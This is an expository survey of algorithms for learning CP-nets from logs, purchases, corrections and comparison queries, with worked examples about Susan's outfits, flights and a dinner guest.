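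The program must still find a network that fits. For swaps, it can do this by placing attributes one at a time. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) gives an algorithm for this task, and Koriche and Zanuttini report that its running time is of order n^k. Complete acyclic networks with a fixed limit on parents are therefore efficiently PAC-learnable from swaps. The algorithm also accepts some, but not all, comparisons between outcomes that differ in several attributes.

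Dimopoulos and colleagues proved that finding a network that fits an arbitrary set of comparisons is NP-hard when attributes may have two or more parents. Alanazi and colleagues note that the problem remains hard even if the two outcomes in every comparison differ in at most two attributes. Under standard assumptions about computation, this hardness also rules out efficient PAC learning by a program that must output a network of this kind. If such a program existed, one could give it random examples from a fixed list of comparisons and require an error smaller than one divided by the length of the list. The resulting network would have to fit every comparison on the list, so the program would have solved the NP-hard problem.

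Dimopoulos and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that every comparison is "transparently entailed" by the user's network, which essentially means that each differing attribute can be checked separately. Suppose the user prefers o to o′. For each attribute on which they differ, the table must rank o's value above o′'s, under either the parent values in o or those in o′. A chain of improvements from o′ to o then always exists. One can build it by going through the attributes from parents to children and scheduling each change either after all the changes to its parents or before all of them. Every swap meets the condition, because the parents of the changed attribute have the same values in both of the swap's outcomes.

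One preference in Susan's network is not transparent. She prefers a black jacket, black pants and a white shirt to a white jacket, white pants and a red shirt. The jacket and pants match in both outfits, so the shirt table ranks red above white in both cases. A chain of improvements still leads from the second outfit to the first because the jacket can change first. The jacket and pants then differ, so changing the shirt to white is an improvement, and the pants can change last. Her network orders 24 pairs of outfits, and this is the only pair whose preference is not transparent.

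Transparency makes the search faster because, once the program has picked a set of parents for an attribute, each comparison requires only that one row or another favour the chosen value. Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi describe this as a reduction to 2-SAT, the problem of satisfying many conditions that each offer two alternatives, which computers can solve quickly. Michael and Papageorgiou (2013) ran the first experiments on the algorithm in *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*. According to Alanazi and colleagues, they also found an efficient way to check whether a comparison is transparent. But the check requires the network, so someone who has only a log cannot be sure that every comparison in it is transparent.

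### Choices that reveal trade-offs

So far, each recorded choice has meant that the user's network ranks one outcome above another. Real choices often settle trade-offs that no CP-net can express. Lang and Mengin (2009), in *The Complexity of Learning Separable ceteris paribus Preferences*, studied what this means for networks without parents. In one of their examples, a traveller makes three choices:

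- a KLM night flight to Heathrow over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick
- an Aeroflot night flight to Heathrow over a KLM day flight to Heathrow
- a KLM day flight to Heathrow over a KLM night flight to Heathrow

No parentless network can imply all three choices, because the second requires ranking night above day and the third requires ranking day above night. The program that added a row for every differing attribute would fail on this log because it assumes that each choice reflects dominance.

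Lang and Mengin propose a weaker requirement, that the network should not imply the opposite of any choice. The traveller must then prefer the chosen value on at least one of the attributes where the flights differ. The third choice shows that she prefers day flights. Her second choice differs from the rejected flight only in being an Aeroflot flight and leaving at night. Since she prefers day flights, she must prefer Aeroflot. Her first choice differs only in being a KLM flight, leaving at night and using Heathrow, so she must prefer Heathrow. These three preferences form the only parentless network that meets the weaker requirement.

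The network predicts that she would choose an Aeroflot day flight to Heathrow over any other flight. It does not predict which she would give up if she could not have both a day flight and Heathrow. If she later chose an Aeroflot night flight to Gatwick over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick, no parentless network would fit all her choices. One possible explanation is that her preferred departure time depends on the airline.

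The weaker requirement is harder to check. Lang and Mengin proved that a program can decide in polynomial time whether some parentless network implies every choice. Deciding whether some parentless network contradicts none of the individual choices is NP-complete, and so is deciding whether one complete ranking can agree with both a parentless network and all the choices together. In practice, a program can check the weaker requirement using general-purpose software that solves logical constraints. If no network fits, similar software can look for one that contradicts as few choices as possible.

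The difference between checking choices one at a time and checking them together matters when a log contains several people's choices. Lang and Mengin imagine a group in which everyone likes fine dinners and money, but some would choose a dinner over 50 dollars and others would choose the money. No single ranking agrees with both choices, but one network can represent the preferences the group shares. It ranks the dinner above no dinner and the money above no money, and leaves open whether the dinner or the money is better.

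### Records of what people bought

Laing (2020), in *Conditional Preference Networks*, notes that preferences between pairs often cannot be observed passively, particularly online, where users choose from many options. She developed a method that learns a conditional preference network (CP-net) from a history of choices instead. In her experiments, the learned networks agreed closely with the true preferences and with later choices.

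In *Learning Conditional Preference Networks: An Approach Based on the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Gimenez and Mengin (2024) used sales records that contain only the products people bought. They assume that a buyer is more likely to buy a product the higher she ranks it, though advertising, special offers and shortages may lead her to buy one she ranks lower.

The method searches for a network that gives a short description of the sales. It describes each product by the smallest set of attribute values that must be fixed for that product to rank highest among the products with those values. The network's top-ranked product needs no fixed values, while a low-ranked one may need many. The description of the sales is therefore short when common purchases need few fixed values. The method also adds a penalty for complicated networks.

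Gimenez and Mengin proved that, for a fixed limit on parents, the number of sales needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attributes. This guarantee concerns how briefly the network describes future sales, so the network may still have the wrong arrows. Finding the network with the shortest average description is NP-complete, so they used a local search that adds, removes and reverses arrows.

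They tested the method on three sets of Renault car sales, with 44 to 87 attributes and about 15,000 to 27,000 cars each. They trained it on 80 per cent of the cars and used the rest to simulate buyers who configured a car one attribute at a time. At each step, the program predicted the next value from those already chosen. A single network predicted 84.7, 87.2 and 91.1 per cent of values correctly on the three sets. Sorting the cars into three clusters and learning a network for each raised this to 88.4, 88.9 and 92.8 per cent.

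This is good evidence that sales records can support useful recommendations. It is much weaker evidence about any one buyer's preferences, because the records contained no information about who bought each car. The networks describe patterns across many buyers, and there was no known true network to compare them with.

Purchases may also fail to show which of two related attributes depends on the other. Suppose diners who order fish soup usually drink white wine, and those who order vegetable soup usually drink red. Their choice of wine may depend on the soup, or their choice of soup on the wine. In *Learning Probabilistic CP-Nets from Observations of Optimal Items*, Bigot, Mengin and Zanuttini (2014) learned from lists of items that were each the best for some user. Gimenez and Mengin describe the method as first learning which attributes are related, then asking comparison questions to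 find the direction of each dependence.

### Combinations that never occur

If a combination of parent values never occurs in a log, the log cannot determine the table row for that combination unless something else rules out one of the alternatives. Suppose Susan's robot considers only the jacket, pants and shirt, and has a log of swaps. The log shows that she always prefers a black jacket to a white one and black pants to white ones. It also contains her choices between red and white shirts, but none from an evening when both the jacket and the pants were white.

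| Jacket | Pants | Susan's choice of shirt in the log | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | red | red | red |
| Black | White | white | white | white |
| White | Black | white | white | white |
| White | White | none recorded | red | white |

Network A is Susan's real network. In Network B, she wants a red shirt only when the jacket and pants are both black. Both networks fit every choice in the log. They also have the same arrows and the same size, so a rule that favours the smaller network does not separate them. Observing the same choices again would not help either.

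The networks differ in more than the missing row. They rank the red and white shirts in opposite orders when the jacket and pants are both white. Network A also ranks two outfits that each have a red shirt and one black garment above the all-white outfit, while Network B leaves both pairs unordered. The networks therefore differ on 3 of the 28 pairs.

Gaps of this kind are likely because Susan wears black whenever she can. If the black jacket and the black pants are each dirty on one evening in ten, independently, she wears both white garments on about one evening in a hundred. A log of 100 evenings has a 37 per cent chance of missing that combination, and the robot would need 299 evenings for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Both shirts would also have to be clean that evening for her choice to show which one she prefers. If a table had ten parents, each independently taking its less preferred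 value one time in ten, all ten would do so together only once in ten billion evenings.

A robot that uses Network B may therefore predict Susan's choices correctly for months and then lay out the wrong shirt when both black garments are in the wash. It could avoid this by asking her beforehand which shirt she would prefer with a white jacket and white pants.

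## Learning the network from corrections and comparison questions

A robot that can ask Susan about her clothes still has to choose which outfits to ask about. With 1,000 attributes, most questions would be about things that don't matter to her. Each correction helps by showing the robot a pair of outcomes that its network gets wrong. In 2009 Koriche and Zanuttini published two algorithms that use corrections to locate mistakes and membership queries to find their causes. One learns any acyclic network, complete or not, as long as every correction is a swap. The other learns only trees, but the two outcomes in a correction may differ in any number of attributes. Both ask the user only about swaps.

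The counts below treat each correction as the reply to an equivalence query, so they assume that a wrong network always draws one.

### How the program uses a correction

The algorithm for acyclic networks starts with an empty network, which ranks nothing. Each correction involves two outcomes that differ in a single attribute X and share a context, meaning the values of all the other attributes. The program then does one of three things.

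- If the user prefers one value of X and the network has no preference about X in that context, the program adds a row. The row's condition lists the context's values for the parents that X has so far.
- If the user prefers one value and the network has a row with the opposite preference, the program adds the new row but now has two rows that contradict each other. X must have a parent that the network lacks, and the program searches for it.
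- If the network ranks one value above the other and the program learns only that the user does not, it adds no row. Again X must have a missing parent, and the program searches for it.

When the program finds a new parent of X, it has to add that parent's value to the condition of every existing row in X's table. To make that value available, it stores with each row the preferred outcome from the correction that created the row. Koriche and Zanuttini call this outcome the row's support. If the robot learned "red above white" on an evening when Susan wore black pants, the support contains black pants. If pants later turn out to be a parent of the shirt, the row becomes "red above white if the pants are black".

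### Finding the parent by halving

Before the search starts, the program already has two contexts with different answers to the same question. For example, the user may prefer red to white in the context of the row's support but not in the context of the correction.

Suppose the program turned the first context into the second by changing one attribute at a time. The answer would be "no" at the start and "yes" at the end, so it would have to change at some step. The attribute changed at that step is a parent.

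The program asks about the halfway point instead of every step. After a "yes", it looks for the change in the first half, and after a "no", in the second half. Each question halves the number of attributes left, so log₂ n questions, rounded up, are enough for n attributes. That is 3 questions for 6 attributes, 10 for 1,000 and 20 for a million.

The search always finds a new parent. Both contexts match the condition of the same row, so they agree on every parent already in the network, and the search never varies those. If the contexts differ in several missing parents, the answer may change back and forth along the way. The search then finds one of them, and later corrections expose any that remain.

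Without corrections, a program would have to find two contexts with opposite answers by itself, which could take many questions for an attribute like the control panel.

Binary search of this kind is older than CP-nets. Feldman (2007), in *Attribute-Efficient and Non-adaptive Learning of Parities and DNF Expressions*, traces it to work on logical functions in the 1990s, where the learner also starts from one positive and one negative example. Feldman also points out a drawback, which is that the learner cannot prepare all its questions in advance because each one depends on the answer to the one before. So Susan's robot has to ask its questions one at a time.

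### Susan's shirt, question by question

In Koriche and Zanuttini's evening dress story, Susan corrects the robot twice, both times when the jacket is black. The robot gets the row "red above white" from an evening with black pants and "white above red" from an evening with white pants. Neither row has a condition yet, so they contradict each other.

Suppose that the coat, hat and shoes also differed between the two evenings, so the robot has more differences to search through. The robot lists the attributes in the order coat, hat, jacket, pants, shirt, shoes. The next morning it asks two questions, each comparing two outfits that differ only in shirt colour, one red and one white.

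| | Coat | Hat | Jacket | Pants | Shoes | Does Susan prefer red to white? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second evening (already known) | parka | small | black | white | flats | no |
| Question 1 | trench | large | black | white | flats | no |
| Question 2 | trench | large | black | black | flats | yes |
| First evening (already known) | trench | large | black | black | heels | yes |

For Question 1, the robot takes the first three attributes from the first evening and the rest from the second. The answer is still "no", so the robot looks further down the list. For Question 2, it takes the pants from the first evening as well, and the answer becomes "yes". The two questions differ only in the pants, so the pants are a parent of the shirt. The robot then takes the conditions from the supports, so the red row applies to black pants and the white row to white pants.

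The robot's network is still wrong about white jackets. Suppose Susan next changes white pants to black ones. The robot adds a row for pants without asking any questions. On a later evening the black jacket is dirty, so the robot lays out the parka, small hat, white jacket, black pants, red shirt and flats. Susan changes the shirt to white. Her choice contradicts the row for black pants, so the robot searches again, this time between that evening's outfit and the support of the red row.

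| | Coat | Hat | Jacket | Pants | Shoes | Does Susan prefer red to white? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later evening (already known) | parka | small | white | black | flats | no |
| Question 3 | trench | large | black | black | flats | yes |
| Question 4 | trench | small | white | black | flats | no |
| Question 5 | trench | large | white | black | flats | no |

Question 3 repeats Question 2, so a robot that remembers answers could skip it. Questions 3 and 5 differ only in the jacket, so the jacket is the other parent. The two older shirt rows have supports with a black jacket, so the robot adds the condition "black jacket" to them and "white jacket" to the newest row.

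Only the row for a white jacket with white pants is still missing. If the robot lays out a white shirt with them, Susan changes it to red, which completes the network. If the robot happens to pick the red shirt, she has nothing to correct and the row stays blank. The algorithm waits for a correction, but a robot could also ask about the blank row.

The whole run takes six corrections and five questions, counting the jacket row the robot had at the start. The coat, hat and shoes never enter the network.

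### Why the number of queries is small

Koriche and Zanuttini prove that, throughout learning, every parent in the program's network is also a parent in the user's smallest network. They also prove that every row matches one of the user's rows, except that its condition may lack some of the parents. A row can therefore be too general for a while, but the program never has to delete a row or a parent.

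The empty network has this property because it contains no rows or parents. When the program adds a row, the user has just shown that preference in that context, so her own table must have a row for it. The condition on the program's row mentions only true parents. When the program adds a parent, it has found two contexts that differ only in that attribute but have different answers, so the parent is real. Each row's support then gives a value of the parent under which the row's preference holds.

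Two of the program's rows can never stand for the same row of the user's table, because the program adds a row only when no existing row gives that preference in that context. Every correction therefore adds at least one row or arrow that the user's network really has. If her network has size |N*|, counted as rows plus arrows, the program runs out of things to add after at most |N*| corrections. One more equivalence query confirms the result. Each search finds a new arrow, so a network with e arrows needs at most e searches. This gives Koriche and Zanuttini's Theorem 2: the algorithm uses at most

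- |N*| + 1 equivalence queries, and
- e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries.

Susan's evening dress network has six rows and two arrows, so the limits are 9 and 2 × 3 = 6. If her wardrobe had 1,000 attributes but she cared about only the same three, the limits would be 9 and 20.

| User's network | Number of attributes | Equivalence queries, at most | Membership queries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evening dress | 6 | 9 | 6 |
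| Evening dress | 1,000 | 9 | 20 |
| Evening dress | 1,000,000 | 9 | 40 |
| Control panel with ten hidden parents | 1,024 | 1,045 | 100 |

The robot needed six corrections instead of eight in the run above because two of them each produced both a row and a parent. A negative correction produces only a parent. If the robot had twice learned only that Susan did not prefer the red shirt, and not that she preferred the white one, it would have needed two more corrections to fill in those rows.

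In the control panel example, a program that only watched and proposed complete networks of size at most n² might need 1.8 × 10^18 corrections. With 100 questions, it needs at most 1,044 corrections, almost all of them to fill in the panel's 1,024 rows. The adversary can still choose the worst corrections, but it can no longer hide the parents, because once the program has seen the customer accept the panel on one machine and decline it on another that the same row covers, it needs at most ten questions to find one of the extras responsible.

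### Attributes that do not matter

An algorithm is attribute-efficient if the number of queries it makes is polynomial in the size of the user's network but grows only polylogarithmically with n (no faster than some fixed power of log n). The algorithm for acyclic networks meets this standard. Its running time still depends on n because it has to read and write outcomes with n values.

Koriche and Zanuttini take this requirement from research on logical functions. Bshouty and Hellerstein (1996), in *Attribute-Efficient Learning in Query and Mistake-Bound Models*, proved that in one query model, broad classes of functions learnable in polynomial time can also be learned attribute-efficiently. Feldman explains that the requirement is useful because in many applications only a few of the possible attributes matter, and examples are scarce or expensive. A shopping site with thousands of product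 features and an impatient customer is in that position.

The saving depends on the corrections as well as the questions. Alanazi and colleagues give the example of a user with no preferences, whose network is empty and has size 0. The algorithm proposes an empty network and stops after one equivalence query confirms it. A program that could only ask about swaps would have to ask about all n attributes to confirm that she has no preferences.

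The algorithm can also learn an approximate network from random comparisons instead of corrections. Under Angluin's conversion, with ε and δ both at 0.05, the nine equivalence queries for the evening dress network take at most 1,167 random swaps in total. The number of attributes doesn't affect this total. Asking questions also saves computing time. The passive method of Dimopoulos and colleagues takes time of order n^k when attributes have at most k parents. With membership queries, Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithm runs in time polynomial in n and the size of the user's network, however many parents an attribute has.

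Both algorithms can also handle attributes with more than two values. For acyclic networks, the program sorts an attribute's d values whenever it writes a new row, which takes about d log₂ d questions. For trees, the simplest extension multiplies the number of questions by d³, though Koriche and Zanuttini expect better methods exist.

### Corrections that involve several attributes

Susan's corrections to her outfits are all swaps, but a flight she books may differ from the robot's suggestion in several attributes. Her network for flights has four relevant attributes.

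| Attribute | Parent | Condition | Susan prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Departure day | none | always | one day before the conference to two |
| Departure time | departure day | one day before | day to night |
| Departure time | departure day | two days before | night to day |
| Ticket class | departure time | night | business to economy |
| Ticket class | departure time | day | economy to business |
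| Stop-over | departure time | night | direct to indirect |

The airline and the seat do not matter to her.

In Koriche and Zanuttini's example, the robot has learned only the row for departure day when Susan chooses the day flight in business class over the night flight in economy class. Both leave one day before the conference. Her network ranks the flight she booked higher because changing economy to business improves the night flight, and then changing night to day improves it again.

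The algorithm for acyclic networks cannot use this correction safely. If the robot treated it as two separate corrections, one for each attribute that differs, it would add the row "business above economy" and store the booked flight as the row's support. But the booked flight leaves by day, and Susan prefers economy on day flights. The row's preference would therefore be false for its support, and the later searches rely on its being true there.

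If Susan then showed that she prefers economy on some other daytime flight, the robot would search between two contexts that have the same answer. Every answer to its questions would be "no", so it would settle by default on the last attribute in its list. Here that is departure time, which happens to be the right parent. However, both supports are daytime flights, so the robot would give both rows the condition "day" and they would still contradict each other.

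A more careful program might look between the two outcomes for a swap that its network ranks incorrectly, but the error can lie elsewhere. Susan prefers a black jacket, black pants and a white shirt to a white jacket, white pants and a red shirt. Suppose a robot has her rows for the jacket and the pants, and both shirt rows for when the jacket and pants match in colour, but neither shirt row for when they don't. It will fail to rank these two outfits, even though the jacket and pants match in both and the missing rows are only for mismatched ones.

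Searching for the whole chain of improvements is not practical in general. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues report that the shortest chain between two outcomes can grow exponentially with n when an acyclic network has no limit on the number of parents. The program would also have to test dominance in its own network to tell whether it had made a mistake. Both problems are manageable when the network is a tree.

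### Learning a tree from a booking

The algorithm for trees learns the full table of every attribute that the user's chain of improvements could require, instead of reconstructing the chain.

Boutilier and colleagues showed that the only attributes a chain may need to change are those on which the two outcomes differ and the ancestors of those attributes. An attribute's value affects the preferences over its descendants in the graph but never those over its ancestors. If the outcomes agree on an attribute and all its descendants, the chain can therefore leave all of these unchanged.

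For each attribute that differs, the program asks four questions. It uses two contexts that are opposite in every attribute, and in each context it asks about the two values in both directions, because a single "no" could mean that the user has no preference. If the attribute has one parent, the parent's value differs between the two contexts, so the four answers give the whole table. If the user has the same preference in both contexts, the attribute has no parent. Otherwise, the program finds the parent by binary search between the contexts and repeats the procedure for the parent, then for the parent's parent, until it reaches an attribute that has no parent or that it has already dealt with.

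After Susan's booking, the robot starts with ticket class. One context is a direct British Airways day flight with a window seat, one day before the conference. The opposite context is an indirect Delta night flight with an aisle seat, two days before the conference.

| Question | Airline | Departure day | Seat | Stop-over | Time | Does Susan prefer … | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Delta | two before | aisle | indirect | night | business to economy? | yes |
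| 2 | Delta | two before | aisle | indirect | night | economy to business? | no |
| 3 | British Airways | one before | window | direct | day | business to economy? | no |
| 4 | British Airways | one before | window | direct | day | economy to business? | yes |
| 5 | Delta | two before | window | direct | day | business to economy? | no |
| 6 | Delta | two before | aisle | direct | day | business to economy? | no |
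| 7 | Delta | two before | aisle | indirect | day | business to economy? | no |

Questions 1 and 7 differ only in the departure time, so departure time is the parent of ticket class. The robot then asks four questions about departure time. Susan prefers a night flight in the Delta context and a day flight in the British Airways one. Three more questions, each asking whether she prefers night to day, find the parent:

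- Delta, economy, two days before, window, direct: yes
- Delta, business, one day before, window, direct: no
- Delta, economy, one day before, window, direct: no

The first and third of these flights differ only in departure day. The robot already has the table for departure day, so it stops. It has learned four rows and two arrows from one booking and 14 questions.

Koriche and Zanuttini's Theorem 4 limits the number of queries the algorithm uses to learn any tree. If v of the n attributes are relevant and the user's network has e arrows, the algorithm uses at most v + 1 equivalence queries and 4v + e⌈log₂ n⌉ membership queries. The flight network has four relevant attributes and three arrows, so the limits are 5 equivalence queries and 16 + 9 = 25 membership queries. For the same network with 1,000 attributes in total, the limits are 5 and 46.

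Susan's robot reaches the limit of 25 questions. It needs 4 for departure day, 14 for ticket class and departure time, and 7 for stop-over, which it learns after a later correction. It needs only three corrections because one of them leads it to two new attributes.

The proof of these limits is simpler than the one for acyclic networks because the program finishes each table before starting the next. Its network is always a correct part of the user's tree, so it never ranks a pair that the user does not, and every correction is positive. Every attribute that differs in a positive correction must be relevant, since otherwise no row could have changed it. Once the program has learned the tables for those attributes and their ancestors, its network ranks the pair correctly. The next correction must therefore involve at least one attribute that the program has not yet learned.

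For the customer who wants 20 extras in an unknown order, a program that only proposed networks might need 184,756 corrections. A program that also asks membership queries needs at most 20 corrections and 175 queries. For 100 extras, the first program might need about 10^29 corrections, and the second at most 100 corrections and 1,093 queries. The program can also learn how to rank two outcomes with fewer queries than there are steps in the shortest chain between them. Koriche and Zanuttini note that the chain can have on the order of n² steps, while the number of queries is on the order of n log n.

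### When a supposed tree is not a tree

The algorithm treats a booking as evidence that the user's network ranks the booked flight higher. Suppose Susan booked a Delta flight with an aisle seat instead of the British Airways night flight. Her network has no rows for airline or seat, so it leaves the two flights incomparable. The robot would ask four questions about the airline and four about the seat, and Susan would answer "no" to all eight. The robot would still have no reason to rank the Delta flight higher, and a program that searched recorded bookings for counterexamples would keep finding this booking.

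A second parent causes a more serious failure. Susan prefers a red shirt when her jacket and pants are both black and when they are both white, so a robot that used the tree algorithm with those two contexts would conclude that the shirt has no parent. Starting from a different outfit would not help, because reversing every attribute never changes whether the jacket and pants match. For example, the opposite of a black jacket with white pants is a white jacket with black pants, and she prefers a white shirt with both.

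The robot would then treat the shirt table as finished. When Susan next changed a red shirt to a white one, the robot would leave its network unchanged and propose the same network again, because it had already dealt with shirts. Other kinds of table fail differently. For the control panel, the answer with every extra differs from the answer with none, so the search would find one of the ten parents, but the program would never look for the other nine.

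The program can detect this kind of failure. If the user's network is a tree and her answers are correct, every correction is positive and involves an attribute that the program has not yet learned. A correction that breaks either rule shows that one of those assumptions is false. If the corrections are swaps, the program can start again with the algorithm for acyclic networks, which allows any number of parents.

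## Learning from comparison questions alone

Koriche and Zanuttini's algorithms need equivalence queries to correct the learned network and, at the end, to confirm that it is right. Alanazi and colleagues doubt that a person can answer such a query. They designed algorithms that learn the whole network from membership queries about swaps.

### Can a user check a whole network?

Alanazi and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect an online shop's customers to check a whole CP-net, as an equivalence query requires. In the only practical uses they know of, a program answers such queries; for example, a verification tool may check a learner's guess about how a piece of software behaves. *Preference Elicitation and Query Learning*, a paper about auctions, also calls equivalence queries "quite unnatural" for learning preferences. According to *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations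 in Logic Puzzles* (2025), pairwise comparisons are the most common kind of query because they demand less of the user.

Koriche and Zanuttini reply that Susan's choices can supply the counterexamples without her seeing the network. Alanazi and colleagues considered this reading and could not think of a reasonable elicitation setting that works this way. They argue that a shop needs to find the product a customer likes best, whereas an equivalence query tests the network's ranking of any two products.

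In the evening dress story, each of Susan's corrections is a real counterexample, but when she wears what the robot laid out, she shows at most that she likes nothing better among the clean clothes. Observed choices can therefore replace the counterexamples, but not the final "yes".

The missing "yes" does little harm if the robot only ever has to pick the best outfit from a full wardrobe. Alanazi and colleagues still want the full network because the user's favourite items may be unavailable and because a full model is easier to adapt when preferences change.

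Auctions offer a more natural question that serves much the same purpose as an equivalence query. In a combinatorial auction, people bid for bundles of goods. Huang, Lock and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies*, describe a demand query, which offers a bidder a bundle at given prices. She either accepts it or names a bundle she would rather have at those prices. Suppose a program believes that she values an apple at 2 dollars and an apple with a banana at 3 dollars, and it sets those prices. If the program is right, she gains nothing from either purchase and has no reason to prefer one. If she would rather buy both fruits than the apple alone, the program has at least one of the two values wrong. Lahaie and Parkes, in *Applying Learning Algorithms to Preference Elicitation*, showed how to turn learning algorithms into elicitation procedures for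 such auctions.

This works because bidders can weigh bundles against money, a comparison that a purely ordinal model leaves out. Huang and colleagues warn that even in auctions, there may be too many queries for people to answer. They had language models question bidders in ordinary language and reached nearly efficient outcomes with up to five times fewer queries than a classical method. Language models also simulated the bidders, so the experiment did not measure how well people handle the questions.

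Allen, Siler and Goldsmith note that psychologists distrust direct elicitation, which includes asking comparison questions. The query counts in this section assume that the user answers every question correctly.

### Two contexts for each attribute of a tree

Suppose a restaurant uses a program to learn a guest's dinner preferences. A dinner has four attributes: soup (fish or vegetable), wine (white or red), dessert (fruit or cake) and table (window or corner). For now, assume each attribute has at most one parent.

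The tree algorithm of Alanazi and colleagues tests every attribute in two opposite contexts, whereas Koriche and Zanuttini's tree algorithm uses this test only after a correction. For the wine, the program could ask whether the guest prefers white to red with fish soup, fruit and a window table, and then ask the same question with vegetable soup, cake and a corner table.

This guest prefers white wine in the first context and red in the second. The answers differ, so the wine has a parent, and the program finds it by binary search. It asks which wine she prefers with vegetable soup, fruit and a window table, and she chooses red. Only the soup has changed from the first context, so the soup is the parent. The answers to the first two questions already give both rows of the preference table for wine.

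For a tree with n attributes and e arrows, this takes at most 2n + e log₂ n questions, with the logarithm rounded up. The count assumes that the network is complete, meaning that every attribute has a full table, so the user has a preference about every swap. Susan's evening dress network is not complete, because she does not care about coats.

If some rows may be missing, the program asks each question in both directions, and the bound doubles to 4n + 2e log₂ n.

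For trees in which every attribute has a table, Alanazi and colleagues' method needs fewer membership queries than Koriche and Zanuttini's, but the saving is less than the half they claim because it affects only the questions about the two contexts, not the searches. For a complete chain of 20 attributes, the bound falls from 175 membership queries to 135. The saving also comes from assuming that the tables are complete, which Koriche and Zanuttini do not assume.

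With possibly incomplete tables, the new bound for the chain is 270. The program can lower it by using a detail from the older algorithm. Once a question gets "yes" in one context and "no" in the other, the search can keep asking it in that direction only. The bound then falls to 4n + e log₂ n, which is 175 for the chain. So when every attribute matters, the program can work without corrections and still need no more questions than before.

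The method also works for attributes with more than two values. If each attribute has m values, the program sorts an attribute's m values in each of m contexts, chosen so that every other attribute takes each of its values once across them. With four values, each sort takes at most five questions, so an attribute needs up to 20 questions before any search.

### Contexts that cover every combination

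Two opposite contexts are not enough when an attribute can have two parents, as in the example of Susan's shirt. The program needs contexts in which the possible parents take every combination of values, but it has not yet identified which attributes are the parents.

Alanazi and colleagues solve this with a universal set. A set of contexts is universal for k if, for any k of the other attributes, each of the 2^k combinations of their values appears in at least one context. With three other attributes and k = 2, four of the eight possible contexts are enough. The first four rows of the table below are such a set, because any two of the columns for soup, wine and table contain all four combinations.

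The algorithm for k-bounded networks handles each attribute as follows.

1. Ask about the attribute in every context of the universal set.
2. If all the answers agree, conclude that the attribute has no parents.
3. If two answers conflict, find a parent by binary search between their contexts.
4. Split the contexts into groups by the values of the parents found so far, and look for a conflict within each group. If there is one, search again between those two contexts.
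5. Stop when no group contains a conflict or when the attribute has k parents. The answers already given fill the table.

Alanazi and colleagues work through a network with four attributes and k = 2. They label the attributes with letters, but the same network can describe the dinner. The guest always prefers fish soup and a window table. She wants white wine with fish soup and red with vegetable soup. She prefers fruit for dessert, except after vegetable soup with red wine, when she prefers cake.

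The program needs six questions about dessert.

| Question | Soup | Wine | Table | Preferred dessert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fish | white | window | fruit |
| 2 | vegetable | white | corner | fruit |
| 3 | fish | red | corner | fruit |
| 4 | vegetable | red | window | cake |
| 5 | fish | red | window | fruit |
| 6 | vegetable | white | window | fruit |

Questions 1 and 4 get conflicting answers, and their contexts differ in soup and wine. Question 5 combines the soup from Question 1 with the wine from Question 4. Its answer differs from Question 4's, and only the soup has changed, so the soup is a parent.

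The program now splits the first four contexts by soup. With fish soup, the guest chose fruit both times. With vegetable soup, she chose fruit in Question 2 and cake in Question 4, so there must be another parent, either the wine or the table. Question 6 differs from Question 4 only in the wine and gets a different answer, so the wine is the second parent, and the program stops. Questions 1 to 4 already cover the four combinations of soup and wine, so the preference table is complete.

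The wine takes five questions, four for the universal set and one to find that it depends on the soup. The soup and the table take four each, because the answers never conflict. In total, the program asks 19 of the 32 possible questions about swaps.

The same four contexts, with jacket, pants and shoes in place of soup, wine and table, would also show that Susan's choice of shirt has a parent. She would choose red in the first context, where the jacket and pants match, and white in the second, where they do not.

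### How large a universal set has to be

Universal sets grow slowly with the number of attributes. For k = 2 and 1,000 attributes, 22 contexts are enough. Each attribute is given a different number from 0 to 999, written with ten binary digits. Each of the ten digit positions provides two contexts, one in which every attribute's value is its own digit at that position and one in which all those values are reversed. In the last two contexts, the values are all 0 or all 1. Any two attributes differ in at least one digit, and the two contexts for that digit give them the values (0, 1) and (1, 0). The last two contexts supply (0, 0) and (1, 1).

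With this set, the program can exactly identify any complete 2-bounded network on 1,000 attributes. It asks 22,000 questions about the contexts and at most 19,970 to find the network's arrows, of which there can be up to 1,997. The total is at most about 42,000 questions, compared with the 318,000 random choices that were enough to learn such a network approximately. According to Alanazi and colleagues, the best earlier bound for learning from membership queries alone was on the order of k·n^(k+1)·2^(k−1), or about four billion here.

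The number of parents matters much more than the number of attributes. The smallest universal set has at least on the order of 2^k log n contexts and at most on the order of k·2^k log n. A simple way to get one is to choose contexts at random. Bshouty and Costa (2017), in *Exact Learning of Juntas from Membership Queries*, give the calculation. The chance that m random contexts miss some combination is at most

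C(n, k) · 2^k · (1 − 1/2^k)^m.

The table shows how many random contexts keep this below 5 per cent when n is 1,000.

| Most parents allowed (k) | Random contexts | Questions about all 1,000 attributes, before any search |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61 | 61,000 |
| 3 | 180 | 180,000 |
| 5 | 1,141 | 1.1 million |
| 10 | about 65,000 | about 65 million |

For small k, a program can check whether its contexts form a universal set before asking the user anything, and draw new ones if they do not. But no person will answer a million questions, so the method is practical only when k is very small and there are few attributes. Alanazi and colleagues suggest approximate learning for preferences with many parents.

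Bshouty and Costa also found that a program can ask fewer questions if it chooses them at random and accepts a small risk of failure. A universal set covers every group of k attributes, but the program needs to cover only the real parents of each attribute. With k = 10 and 1,000 attributes, about 17,000 random contexts have at least a 95 per cent chance of covering the parents of every attribute. The program cannot check the coverage beforehand because it does not yet know which attributes are the parents.

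### What the corrections were saving

Susan's flight network, which has four relevant attributes and three arrows, shows what a program loses without corrections. The table compares the bounds for a program that asks only comparison questions with those for Koriche and Zanuttini's tree algorithm.

| Attributes in total | Comparison questions alone | Equivalence queries and comparison questions |
|---|---|---|
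| 6 | 42 | 5 + 25 = 30 |
| 1,000 | 4,060 | 5 + 46 = 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 4,000,120 | 5 + 76 = 81 |

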